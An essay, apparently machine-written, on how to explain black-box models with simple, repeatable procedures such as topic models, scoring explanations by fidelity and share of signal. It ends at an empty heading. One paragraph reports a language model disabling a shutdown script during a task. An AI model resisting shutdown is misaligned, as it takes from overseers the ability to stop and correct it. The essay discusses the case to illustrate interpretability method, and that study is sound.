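# Whether a black-box model can be explained by a simple, repeatable procedure, and what a failure to explain would show

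## What counts as explaining a model, and how an explanation is scored

A machine-learning model is a program that turns an input (a loan application, an X-ray, a paragraph of text) into an output (a risk score, a diagnosis, the next word). Instead of programmers writing its rules, a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, of which there may be billions, until the outputs fit a large body of examples. Researchers call this a black-box model because people can observe its outputs but cannot read the reasons for them in those numbers.

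Secrecy can make a model a black box, just as complexity can. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could read the formula if the company released it. A large language model, which writes text by predicting one word or piece of a word at a time, is different because it stays opaque even when its owner publishes every number in it.

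There are many methods for explaining black-box models. Some researchers hold that a claim to have explained a model means little until someone has compared the explanation with a simple procedure that anyone can repeat, such as sorting texts into topics and predicting the model's output from the topic. When the simple procedure fails, it is unclear whether the procedure was too weak or the model's behaviour has no simple explanation.

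In most of this literature, an explanation is a second, simpler model that predicts the black box's outputs. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) require this model to imitate the black box accurately and to be understandable to a person. They find that researchers generally accept only a few forms as understandable: decision trees (a branching series of questions), if-then rules, and linear models (a weighted sum of the input's features). The explainer is whatever produces the simpler model, and it can be a statistical procedure, a language model or a person. Here, a simple procedure means an explainer with few choices and fully stated steps, so that a second person who runs it gets the same result.

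### Predicting the model, predicting the world, describing the machinery

Suppose a bank's model predicts whether borrowers will repay. Someone trying to explain it might predict the model's output for a given borrower, predict whether the borrower will actually repay, or describe how the model computes its output from the application form. People often confuse these three tasks, but success at one guarantees very little about the others.

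The score for predicting the model's output is fidelity; the score for predicting the real outcome is accuracy. For yes-or-no outputs, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, define fidelity as the share of inputs on which the stand-in *c* and the black box *b* agree:

fidelity(c) = (number of inputs x with c(x) = b(x)) / (number of all inputs)

The inputs should be ones the explainer did not see while building the stand-in. Otherwise the stand-in could score well by memorising.

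Suppose the bank's model and a three-line rule each predict repayment correctly for 70 of the same 100 borrowers. If their mistakes fall on different people, both are right about 40 borrowers and they disagree on the other 60. The rule then predicts repayment as well as the model does, but it matches the model's predictions only 40 percent of the time, a lower fidelity than the 50 percent expected from a coin flip. When both accuracies are 70 percent, fidelity can be anywhere from 40 to 100 percent, depending on how much the mistakes overlap.

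Rudin reports that a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences is as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida, with similar rates of false alarms and misses. That is a good argument that courts do not need COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. But the rules do not explain COMPAS, because they could have similar error rates and still flag different people.

A predictor can also be useless about the world but informative about a model. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained small and large language models on ten different collections of text and compared how the choice of collection affected each model's errors. On two standard tests, the small models answered no better than chance, yet their errors correlated closely with the large model's across the collections. This correlation is a looser kind of tracking than fidelity,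 which measures agreement on individual answers.

Saying that an explanation describes the model's computation is a stronger claim than either. Rudin again uses COMPAS as the example. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the fitted model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, so a stand-in model that uses race can reproduce the scores of a formula that does not use it. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS is such a formula.

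A high-fidelity explanation can hide a model's unfairness, as well as suggest unfairness that isn't there. Aïvodji and colleagues wrote an algorithm that searches for rule lists that agree closely with an unfair model but treat two groups more equally than the model does. It found such lists on two real datasets, one on income and one on reoffending. For example, suppose a model approves 40 percent of an 800-person majority and 20 percent of a 200-person minority. An explanation that copies every decision except 40 of the minority's rejections, which it changes to approvals, has a fidelity of 96 percent and shows no gap between the groups. The model's unfairness is entirely in the residual, the part of its behaviour that the explanation does not predict.

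Researchers can also look inside the model to try to study its computation directly. Language models represent a text as an embedding, a list of numbers that is usually similar for texts with similar meanings. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a few active features out of a great many. Researchers hope that each feature has a meaning a person can name. The autoencoder is also a stand-in, though for the model's internals, so the same worry applies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this research, points out that two networks can produce the same output by different algorithms. A stand-in may therefore contain features that the original lacks, and finding no mechanism for deception in the stand-in does not show that the model has none.

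A plausible-looking result also doesn't prove that there was anything to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an experiment on a language model whose internal numbers were random, so it had learned nothing. A simple classifier could still predict the sentiment of film reviews from the model's embeddings with better than trivial accuracy. Random embeddings still differ from word to word, and harsh reviews use different words from kind ones, so the classifier could decode sentiment that no trained mechanism had computed. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends that researchers name the exact quantity a claim is about before they measure anything.

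### From a raw score to a share of signal

Two scores are very common in this field. AUC ("area under the curve") is used for yes-or-no targets. It is the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen "yes" case a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case, so guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1. R² is used for numerical targets. It compares the predictor's squared errors with those from always guessing the average, and it is 0 if the predictor does no better and 1 if it makes no errors.

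Neither number tells a reader whether the result is good. An accuracy of 55 percent would be a triumph for predicting whether a share price rises and a disgrace for predicting the movement of a planet, an example that Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017), in *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?*, use to introduce a measure they call completeness. They were writing about theories of human behaviour. The measure carries over to explanations of models without any change, and "share of signal" is a plainer name for it here:

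share of signal = (floor error − explanation error) / (floor error − ceiling error)

The floor is the score reached with no explanation, for instance by always guessing the average. The ceiling is the best score any known predictor reaches. If the floor error is 100, the explanation's error is 60 and the ceiling error is 50, the explanation removes 40 of the 50 points of error that the best known predictor removes, so its share of signal is 80 percent. For scores where higher is better, such as AUC, the same fraction applies with the signs reversed. R² is the special case where the floor is always guessing the average and the ceiling is perfect prediction.

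*Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) shows how much the ceiling matters. One of its datasets holds 8,906 answers from 179 students, who were asked what sure sum they would accept in place of a lottery ticket, for 50 different lotteries. Guessing the lottery's average payout gives a mean squared error of 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory, a well-known account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities, reduces the error to 67.38, which is 35 percent of the way to zero. A formula based only on the lottery can't reach zero, because different students give different answers about the same lottery. For a ceiling, the economists used a lookup table that predicts the average answer for each lottery, and its error was 65.58. Prospect theory therefore achieves (103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58), or 95 percent, of the possible reduction in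 error.

Their study of fake randomness had the opposite result. They asked people to make up sequences of eight coin flips, then tried to predict the last flip from the first seven. Guessing 50–50 gives an error of 0.25, the better of two published theories gives 0.2492, and a table with a row for each of the 128 possible openings gives 0.2441. The three errors are close, but the theory achieves only 14 percent of the table's improvement over guessing.

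A share of signal can mislead because it depends on more than the explanation. The ceiling is the lowest error anyone has reached so far. If a better predictor cut the ceiling error in the first example from 50 to 20, the same explanation's share would fall from 80 percent to 50 percent. The ceiling also depends on what information the predictor may use. A model that always gives the same output for the same input has, strictly speaking, a ceiling error of zero, because anyone with access can run it again. It is usually more useful to compare the explanation with the best predictor that sees the same features. The share also varies with the dataset. Fudenberg and colleagues scored one theory of how people play unfamiliar games at 68 percent on one set of games and 97 percent on another.

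A flexible enough explanation can score well on almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with restrictiveness, a measure of how much conceivable behaviour a theory rules out. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) goes further by taking each theory's parameters from the range that earlier literature supports, instead of fitting them to the data under test. Prospect theory then keeps 66 percent of its fitted completeness, while disappointment aversion, a rival theory, keeps only 3 percent, so nearly all of the rival's apparent success came from fitting. An explainer with many adjustable choices may score well for the same reason.

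### The case for a simple baseline, and the reply

A baseline is a simpler method, run on the same data and scored in the same way, that a more elaborate method must beat. Suppose an explainer uses a large language model to describe another model's behaviour and reaches 80 percent of the signal. If a baseline that uses only the length of the text reaches 78 percent, the descriptions add two percentage points. Repeatability also matters, and the score does not measure it. If an explainer involves fifty undocumented choices, its user has fifty chances to get a pleasing result by luck, and a critic who gets a different result cannot tell whether the claim is wrong or the settings differ.

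Publishing incentives make this worse. Rudin complains that machine learning journals and conferences tend to reject papers that show small gains, which encourages authors to leave out strong baselines or tune them badly. She is writing about predictive models, but papers on explainers face the same publishing culture. A commenter on Jessica Hullman's statistics blog post *Not being able to say why you see a 2* (2021) says he built elaborate models of fire risk on power lines, then tried the same variables in an ordinary logistic regression and found that it did equally well.

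Google DeepMind's interpretability team now recommends trying simple methods first, a policy that *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) calls "method minimalism." The paper's example is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down while it was working through mathematics problems. This looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning and hypothesized that the instruction to finish the problems conflicted with the instruction to allow the shutdown. They then added a sentence to the prompt saying that shutdown took absolute priority, and the model complied every time. The explanation passed a test that it could have failed, and the team reached it without examining the network's internals.

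*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 forum post, objects that practical performance and understanding of the model are separate measures. A method can improve a practical metric and teach nothing about the model, or reveal real structure inside it and still lose to a simple baseline on the task someone happened to choose. Google DeepMind concedes part of this. Its team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders after disappointing results on practical tasks, but still considers them useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

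The best evidence for the reply comes from Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small language models to match brackets in long nested sequences, then simplified one internal component by reducing its lists of 32 numbers to as few as four dimensions. On sequences with familiar bracket patterns, the simplified model made nearly 100 percent of the same predictions as the original. On unfamiliar patterns, the original still worked almost perfectly, but the simplified model diverged considerably from it. So a simplified model can match the original on ordinary inputs and still lack the part that lets the original handle new ones. This matters for rare and dangerous behaviour, because an average over ordinary inputs gives rare behaviour almost no weight.

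The reply is no reason to skip the baseline. The comparison that Friedman and colleagues made on unfamiliar input also measures fidelity, but on better-chosen data. If an elaborate explainer has found real structure, it should correctly predict at least one case that the simple procedure gets wrong, and its users can look for that case.

### Rudin's alternative: do without the stand-in

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin prefers models that people can read from the start, which need no separate explanation. She begins by arguing that an explanation with perfect fidelity would simply be the model, so its owner could throw the original away. An explanation with less than perfect fidelity is wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time, it is wrong 10 percent of the time, and the person affected by a decision cannot tell whether it is wrong in their case.

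Rudin calls the common belief that readable models must predict less well a myth, at least for data whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, she found that the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1 percent, while being able to read the results and repair the data improved performance significantly. In a 2018 contest on credit risk, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but readable models predicted just as well.

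Rudin also offers a reason to expect this. With finite data, many different models usually have nearly the same accuracy, and these models are called the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. Rudin presents this argument as a hypothesis. Even if it is correct, it supports only the existence of a simple model about as accurate as the black box, not a simple explanation of the particular black box that a company has already deployed.

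The objection is that simple models are not always as accurate as black boxes. In Hullman's post, her co-blogger Keith largely sides with Rudin but grants that simple models have yet to match black boxes in some application areas. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models, which sum a separate contribution from each feature, lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many features in combination, though they stay competitive on small tables of data. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a comparison on 16 biological and pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models performed better by a limited margin. In *XNNTab* (2025), standard readable models do worse than black boxes on nearly every dataset, while a neural network with a built-in sparse autoencoder comes close to them, but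 that network counts as readable only if its features are labeled correctly. The broadest test, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), ran sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets and found that, for numerical targets, characteristics of the data predict which methods will do well.

Rudin's position is that people should try a readable model first, and that whoever sells a black box should show what it adds. This holds up well as a default for tabular data but is much weaker for text and images. She points to image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples and lose little accuracy, but nothing comparable exists for the largest language models, and Google DeepMind sees no sign that readable designs will become cheap enough for them. People who want to understand those models still need stand-ins for them.

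### Five readings of a failure

When an explanation reaches only a small share of the signal, or a low raw score, at least five things could be responsible.

Part of what the explainer tries to predict may be random noise, as when two people rate the same answer differently or a language model picks its words partly at random. A correct ceiling excludes this noise, which is why 67.38 could be a near-perfect result for prospect theory.

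An explanation may fail because the explainer saw too few examples to learn a pattern that exists. Fudenberg and colleagues used a lookup table to predict coin flips that people had made up. With the full dataset, the table was their best predictor. With a tenth of the data, its error was 0.2592, worse than guessing. Anyone with only the smaller dataset would have wrongly concluded that people make up coin flips unpredictably.

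A **weak explainer** may have the right information but combine it badly. Kleinberg and colleagues tested for this by giving standard learning algorithms features that earlier researchers had proposed for the coin-flip problem. The algorithms predicted nearly as well as the lookup table, while the published theories had reached about 15 percent of the achievable gain. The existing features were therefore enough to capture most of the signal the theories had missed.

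An explanation can fail because it lacks the right terms. If a model reacts to sarcasm but the explanation can only refer to topics, more data and a better fit will not help much. The remaining error is easy to mistake for noise. In the lottery study, sorting the students into three types by their other answers reduced the lookup table's error from 65.58 to 55.45, though on a somewhat different split of the data. Some of the error that had looked irreducible came from a variable missing from the table.

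**A behaviour with no short description.** The model's outputs may follow a rule that can't be stated briefly in any vocabulary a person could use. Mathematicians can prove that such functions exist, but showing that a particular trained model computes one is much harder, because another explainer may succeed where one has failed.

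## Topic modelling as an explanation that anyone can repeat

A topic model is probably the easiest explainer to repeat for models that take text as input. It is a statistical method that sorts a collection of texts into themes without anyone naming the themes in advance. If a black box outputs yes for most texts about football and no for most texts about tax, a person can state the pattern in one sentence and a critic can count the exceptions.

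### How the two standard methods find topics

Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which dates from 2003, treats a text as a bag of words, so word order plays no part. It starts from an artificial recipe for producing a text:

1. Draw the text's mixture of topics, for example 70 percent football and 30 percent money.
2. For each word position, draw one topic from that mixture.
3. Draw a word from that topic, which is a list of probabilities covering the whole vocabulary.

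If "goal" makes up 4 percent of the football topic and 0.1 percent of the money topic, it should make up 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0.1, or about 2.8 percent, of this text.

Nobody writes this way, but software can run the recipe backwards and look for topics and mixtures that would make the actual texts likely. A common technique, Gibbs sampling, begins by giving every word in the collection a random topic. The program then revisits each word many times and redraws its topic, choosing topic k with a chance proportional to

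(other words in this text with topic k + α) × (times this word has topic k elsewhere + β) / (all words with topic k + β × vocabulary size)

where α and β are small constants that keep every chance above zero. A word therefore tends to join a topic that is already common in its text and already contains the same word elsewhere. After a thousand or so passes, words that keep turning up in the same texts have mostly gathered in the same topics. The user chooses the number of topics beforehand, and the program returns them numbered, without names.

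Grootendorst (2022), in *BERTopic*, replaced the recipe with clustering. A language model turns each text into an embedding. A program called UMAP then compresses the embeddings, because distances in a space with hundreds of dimensions all start to look alike. Another program, HDBSCAN, finds dense groups of texts and sets aside those that fit no group as outliers. Only then does BERTopic look for words to describe each cluster, scoring them by

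score = (count of the word in the cluster) × log(1 + A / count of the word in all clusters)

where A is the average number of words per cluster. Suppose there are 100 clusters of 1,000 words each. "The" occurs 50 times in one cluster and 5,000 times overall, so it scores 50 × log(1.2), or about 9. "Goalkeeper" occurs 20 times in the cluster and 25 times overall, so it scores 20 × log(41), or about 74, and goes to the top of the list. A user who wants fewer topics can have the program merge the rarest one into its most similar neighbour, again and again.

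LDA treats each text as a mixture of all the topics, while BERTopic assigns it one topic or none. BERTopic can group two texts that share a subject but few words. But the explainer then contains a black box of its own, the model that makes the embeddings.

### Relating topics to a classifier's answers

Rosenman, Feder and colleagues offer a tool that applies LDA to any yes-or-no text classifier in *Interpreting Blackbox Text Classifiers with LDA-Based Topic Models*. The method comes from Oved, Feder and Reichart's *Predicting In-game Actions from Interviews of NBA Players* (2019). They trained neural networks on pre-game interviews with 36 players to predict whether a player would exceed his own average on seven measures, such as points and personal fouls. Their best text-only network, built on the language model BERT, was right about points 60.1 percent of the time, compared with 52.4 percent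 for always giving the more common answer.

They then fitted LDA to the interviews and settled on 36 topics, the number that gave the most coherent word lists. For each measure, they split the test interviews by what the network had predicted, ignoring what the player went on to do. This keeps the explanation aimed at the model instead of at basketball. They picked the topic z with the highest value of

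score(z) = sum over texts of (prediction × share of topic z in the text)

where the prediction counts as 1 for "above average" and −1 otherwise. Finally, they grouped the interviews by the winning topic's share, in steps of a tenth, and averaged the network's confidence in each group. Confidence rose with the topic's share for six of the seven measures.

For points, the winning topic's top words include "fun," "star" and "enjoy." For fouls, they include "aggressive," "defensively" and "guard." The network may plausibly have picked up a mood or a style of play, but a reader who expects a connection will usually find one. The paper is inconsistent about how many topics are related to the task. Its analysis calls the topics for both measures of shot distance unrelated, which leaves five, but its conclusion counts six.

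The score also adds up topic shares without averaging them within each group, so it can mislead when a classifier labels many more texts yes than no. Suppose 70 texts are labelled yes and 30 no. A filler topic that takes up half of every text scores 0.5 × 70 − 0.5 × 30 = 20. A topic that takes up a fifth of every yes text and is absent from every no text scores only 0.2 × 70 = 14, so the filler topic ranks higher even though it is equally common in both groups. The basketball labels were fairly balanced, which reduces the risk there, but the later tool uses the same sum for any classifier its user supplies.

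Oved and colleagues write that they need to quantify how strongly topics and predictions correlate in order to know how well the topics explain the network. They map the correlation for each topic separately, but they never report the fidelity of a rule that uses only the topics. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the topics account for most of the network's behaviour or very little of it.

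Because LDA never sees the predictions, the same topics can serve for several models. Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2023), in *TopEx*, use this to compare language models. They start from Shapley values, which credit each word with the average change in the model's output when that word joins different subsets of the others. Averaging the size of these credits over a dataset gives each word w an importance g(w), which they pass on to the topics:

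G(topic) = sum over words w of P(topic | w) × g(w)

They trained two small language models, DistilRoBERTa and GPT-2, to predict the star ratings of Yelp reviews. The two were about equally good at spotting five-star reviews, with accuracies of 78.1 and 76.2 percent. When each model's topic importances were scaled to sum to 1, a dining topic had 0.012 more weight in DistilRoBERTa, and a topic of negative words had 0.012 more in GPT-2. These differences are small and may be noise, since the paper doesn't report how much the importances would vary between training runs of the same model.

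### What 82 percent agreement leaves open

Suppose a topic model sorts 1,000 texts into three topics, and a classifier labels each text. A topic-only rule gives each text the classifier's most common label for that text's topic.

| Topic | Texts | Classifier says yes | Rule says | Texts on which they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 360 (90%) | yes | 360 |
| B | 200 | 100 (50%) | either | 100 |
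| C | 400 | 40 (10%) | no | 360 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | | 820 |

The rule agrees with the classifier on 82 percent of the texts, and a constant guess agrees on 50 percent. With perfect agreement as the ceiling, the share of signal is (82 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 64 percent. No rule that uses only these three labels can do better on these texts. The disagreement on the other 18 percent comes either from something the labels leave out or from noise.

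Noise is the easiest to check, by running the classifier twice on the same texts. If the answers never change, none of the 180 disagreements is noise. If the classifier instead answered at random, with probabilities that depended only on the topic, the topics would already explain everything except the randomness. The two runs would then agree on 82 percent of the texts in A and C (0.9² + 0.1²) and on half of those in B, which is 75.6 percent overall.

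If the 18 percent disagreement isn't noise, topic B is the place to look for a cause, since it holds 100 of the 180 disagreements. The topic may combine two subjects. If B consisted of 100 film reviews, of which the classifier accepts 95, and 100 book reviews, of which it accepts 5, splitting the topic would raise the agreement to 91 percent. The topic model may also have misplaced some texts, or the rule may treat a text that is 55 percent A and 45 percent C as if it were all A. Or the classifier may respond to something other than subject, such as length or the word "refund." Anyone can test such a guess by adding the feature to the rule and scoring the new rule on new texts. If many good guesses fail, it becomes more likely that the behaviour has no short description, but the 18 percent alone is not evidence of that.

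The 82 percent also needs checking, because if the texts in topic A contain more exclamation marks, a classifier that only counts exclamation marks could produce the same table. To rule this out, someone has to change the subject of a text without changing its punctuation, or the reverse.

LDA finds its topics from the texts alone, so they may cut across the distinctions that matter to the classifier's output. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, tune their themes to the model instead, much as in supervised topic modelling, where the labels help to shape the topics. Their themes, which they call concepts, are directions in the network's internal numbers. They score a set of concepts by

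completeness = (best accuracy using only the concepts − chance accuracy) / (model's accuracy − chance accuracy)

which is a share of signal with chance as the floor and the model's own accuracy as the ceiling. For a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90 percent accuracy, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. That corresponds to an accuracy of about 89 percent.

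They also added five typical snippets of the most bluntly negative concept to every test review, which lowered the average prediction score from 0.516 to 0.103. Snippets of the most positive concept instead raised it to 0.678, and random sentences left it at 0.498. Compared with a correlation, this is better evidence that the network responds to the kind of language each concept covers.

The completeness score of 0.97 depends on a second neural network, with 500 hidden units, which Yeh and colleagues use to turn concept scores back into the original network's internal numbers. Part of the explanation is therefore opaque too. Completeness also counts correct labels, so it measures accuracy, not fidelity to the original network.

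They give an example in which a partial explanation does not help predict the model's output. Suppose a model outputs 1 whenever an odd number of independent on-off features are on, and each feature is on half the time. Someone who knows every feature but one can still only guess the output. Completeness stays at 0 until the last feature is included, then rises to 1, so a low score does not prove that the themes found so far are irrelevant.

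### What changes from one run to the next

Topic models start from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. A second person using the same seed, data and software should get the same topics, but changing the seed shifts them. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about AI in education, refitted its LDA model with five more seeds. It matched each topic to its nearest counterpart in another run, and the paired word lists had roughly half their words in common (an average overlap of about 0.34, calculated as words in both lists divided by words in either). Overall quality scores barely changed. The study warns that its 17 named themes reflect one particular seed.

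Clustering methods have the same problem. *TriTopic* (2026), which promotes a rival method, reports that standard implementations often score only about 0.72 for agreement between runs, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Stability also depends on the number of topics. *The Differential Meaning of Models* (2025) found that changing LDA's seed had the largest effect with 5 topics and the smallest with 200, among the sizes it tried.

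Newer topic models can be less stable than older ones. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?*, compared four neural topic models with MALLET, a long-established LDA program, and found MALLET significantly more stable. Across ten runs with different settings, MALLET's weather topic kept words such as "storm," "tropical" and "hurricane," while one neural model's weather topic shifted to "dvorak" and "southwestward." None of 35 recent papers that proposed neural topic models had compared the models on stability.

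Even perfect stability would not show that the topics are right. In *Repeatability is not recovery*, Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) generated artificial texts by the process that LDA assumes, so they knew the true topics. For each of five kinds of topic, they made 50 collections and fitted LDA to each one 50 times. The fitted topics generally resembled one another more than they resembled the true ones. The main exception was the easiest case, in which the true topics shared no words and LDA recovered their top ten words at least as well as it reproduced its own from run to run.

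When topics are used to explain a classifier, finding the true topics matters less than fidelity, the share of the classifier's answers that the topics predict. Two runs can divide the texts differently and both predict 82 percent of the answers. It would make sense to run the topic model with many seeds, report the range of fidelity, and rely on a particular topic only if it recurs across runs.

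Researchers have no agreed way to choose the number of topics. In the artificial texts, which had ten true topics, LDA's repeatability usually pointed to a number near ten. Coherence, an automatic score for how well a topic's top words belong together, tended to point to fewer topics when the topics' vocabularies overlapped. On real posts from 20 internet discussion groups, the top words were most repeatable near 20 topics, but coherence kept rising beyond that.

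Choosing the number of topics that gives the best agreement with the classifier is risky unless agreement is tested on new texts. A null control, a run in which there is nothing to explain, shows why. If a classifier tosses a fair coin for each of 999 texts, and the texts are sorted into 333 topics of three, a rule that follows the majority in each topic will agree with the coin about 75 percent of the time on those texts but only half the time on new ones.

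Cleaning the text also affects the result. According to *LDA Explanation*, the documentation for Rosenman and colleagues' tool, the program removes capitals, punctuation, very common words and all words shorter than three letters before it fits the topics. The classifier still gets the original text. The explainer therefore has no access to the word "no" or to exclamation marks, and if the classifier's output depends on either, adding more topics will not reliably reveal that dependence. Repeating the analysis requires the list of removed words as well as the seed.

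### Who names the topics, and whether the names work

The topic-only rule identifies topics by number, so a bad name does not lower its score. But a person reading the explanation has only each topic's name and word list to go by. One topic in Havaldar and colleagues' results is named "xbubzx," although they named the topics by hand and thought all of them easy to name.

Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *PROXANN*, tested whether people can name a topic and then apply the name to further texts. An annotator saw 15 keywords and seven texts from one topic and wrote a label for it. The annotator then rated from 1 to 5 how well seven further texts fitted the label, and ranked them. The researchers used two collections, Wikipedia articles and summaries of bills in the US Congress. For each collection, they took eight topics from each of three models, and they recruited at least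 four annotators per topic.

On Wikipedia, agreement between annotators about how well texts fit a topic was 0.71 for MALLET's topics, 0.57 for BERTopic's and 0.55 for those of a neural model, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the bills, all three scored between 0.31 and 0.37. Groups made from Wikipedia's own categories reached 0.80, which suggests that the task was clear and that the topics caused much of the disagreement. The researchers caution against ranking the models by these figures, because they vary a lot from topic to topic. But MALLET's ordering of the Wikipedia texts also correlated best with the annotators' ratings, and for several BERTopic topics the correlation was negative.

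Labels for the same topic could differ in important ways. For one topic about bills, with the keywords "act," "consumer," "credit," "employee" and "card," the labels ranged from "Individual Protection Laws" to "Labor and Employment Legislation." If a classifier output "yes" for this topic, those two labels would lead a reader to expect different outputs for a bill about credit cards.

The study also gave the whole task to language models. The best of them agreed with the annotators about as well as another annotator would. Using such a model makes naming topics easier to repeat, if the user records the model version and the prompt. Coherence scores barely correlated with the human judgments, so choosing topics by coherence does not guarantee that people can use them.

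Language models can also find the topics. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help*, Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025) compared LDA with two methods that do this, TopicGPT and LLooM, and with their own tool, BASS. In BASS, a language model suggests topics and a person accepts or changes them. The study recruited 120 people, 15 for each combination of tool and collection. The two collections were real bills and 2,000 invented science-fiction summaries. Participants answered questions about their collection before and after using the tool.

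All the tools helped. In automatic comparisons with reference answers, the language-model methods had no significant advantage over LDA. Separate judges compared pairs of answers and, on the bills, preferred those from all three language-model tools to those from LDA. TopicGPT fell behind on science fiction, where it had produced one broad topic, "Science and Technology," and three subtopics. BASS came first on both collections, but users complained about the effort it required.

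The researchers asked GPT-4 to list topics for each collection without showing it any texts. More than 95 percent of its topics for the bills were among the official ones, but none of its science-fiction topics were. So a language model can produce a convincing list of topics from memory, and its success on a familiar collection is weak evidence of how well it has read the texts. This matters for any explanation that a language model writes. LDA has no such memory, but its users complained of confusing keywords and near-duplicates such as "bank" and "banks."

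Two people can still read the same word list differently, so WE1S, a digital humanities project, has researchers write down how they reached their reading. Liu (2019), describing the project's interpretation protocol, complains that researchers often look into the black box, announce a pattern, and offer one cherry-picked example and a graph. Researchers who follow the protocol look at a set of features, then assign labels and repeatedly take notes, and finally write a report. The protocol's survey forms and documents are divided into modules, such as "Analyze a topic," which users can combine to suit their question. Liu grants that there is no certain way to standardise interpretation. But a critic who has the notes can at least see where a label came from and dispute that step.

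### Sparse autoencoders as topic models

Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, argue that sparse autoencoders are closely related to topic models, though they look like much more elaborate explainers. They rewrite LDA's recipe so that it produces an embedding instead of a list of words. A text still has a mixture of topics, but each topic is now a direction in the space of embeddings. The embedding is the sum of a series of steps, plus some noise. Each step has a random length and points roughly in the direction of a topic drawn from the text's mixture.

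They then make three assumptions. Each embedding is the sum of very many very small steps, all steps for a topic point in exactly the same direction, and the total strengths of different topics are independent once the mixture is fixed. The recipe then simplifies to

D = Wa + noise

where D is the embedding, each column of W is a topic's direction, and each entry of a is that topic's share of the text multiplied by the text's total strength. The next step is to find the most probable a for a given D. If the noise is normal with variance σ², larger total strengths are exponentially less likely at rate β, and all mixtures are equally likely beforehand, the answer is the a that minimises

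‖D − Wa‖² / (2σ²) + β × (sum of the entries of a), with no entry below zero

This is a standard training objective for sparse autoencoders. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the embedding, and the second penalises total activity, which pushes many features to zero.

One step of the derivation is loose. Girrbach and Akata can replace the randomly varying topic strengths with the text's average mixture only if κ, which is roughly the number of steps times their size, is large. But they set κ to 1 to get the simple penalty in the second term. The derivation therefore better supports the claim that the two methods are closely related than the claim that they are identical.

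They also built a working topic model by merging an autoencoder's 3,072 features into between 50 and 500 topics. In one test, a language model saw five words from a topic and one from outside it, and had to pick the outsider. Guessing would succeed about 17 percent of the time. With 50 topics, the language model succeeded 54 percent of the time for the merged features and 45 percent for the best of eight neural topic models. The comparison leaves out classical LDA, which Hoyle and colleagues found in 2022 to be more stable than neural models. It also leaves out BERTopic, because it gives each text at most one topic.

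Girrbach and Akata conclude that features are themes that combine to make up an embedding, and that people should not expect to control the model by turning individual features on or off. This conclusion would fit with other researchers' disappointing attempts to steer models with features, but the derivation does not prove it. Training with this objective could also find directions that the network uses in its computation, and only an intervention on the network would show whether it had. The derivation also concerns embeddings of whole texts, whereas researchers who study the internal workings of language models often train autoencoders on the numbers for a single word in its context, where "theme" is a less natural description of a feature.

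If an autoencoder is a kind of topic model, then comparing topics with autoencoder features means comparing two topic models with different inputs and sizes. LDA might find 30 topics from word counts, while the autoencoder finds thousands of features in an embedding that also carries sentiment, length and style. If the autoencoder does better, the reason could be the richer input or having a hundred times as many categories. To find out which, a researcher can merge the features down to 30, or cluster the same embeddings into 30 groups, and then compare how well each version predicts the black box's answers on new texts.

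## Predicting clicks, ratings and party from text

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) present HypotheSAEs, a method that produces short descriptions, such as "asks a question directly to the reader," and tests whether they predict an outcome. They ran BERTopic and a sparse autoencoder on the same embeddings and kept 20 themes from each, so the autoencoder did not have its usual advantage of richer input.

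The outcomes are which of two headlines drew more clicks, how many stars a restaurant review gave, and which party a speaker in Congress belonged to. Because these are facts about the world, the scores measure accuracy, not fidelity to a model, and the findings explain the data instead of one model's reasoning. The same steps could be applied to a classifier by replacing the real outcomes with the classifier's answers, and the same authors later applied them to human preferences. The original study still helps judge failed explanations, because it measures how much a topic model misses and shows where a richer explainer loses signal.

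### Three steps and a fair rival

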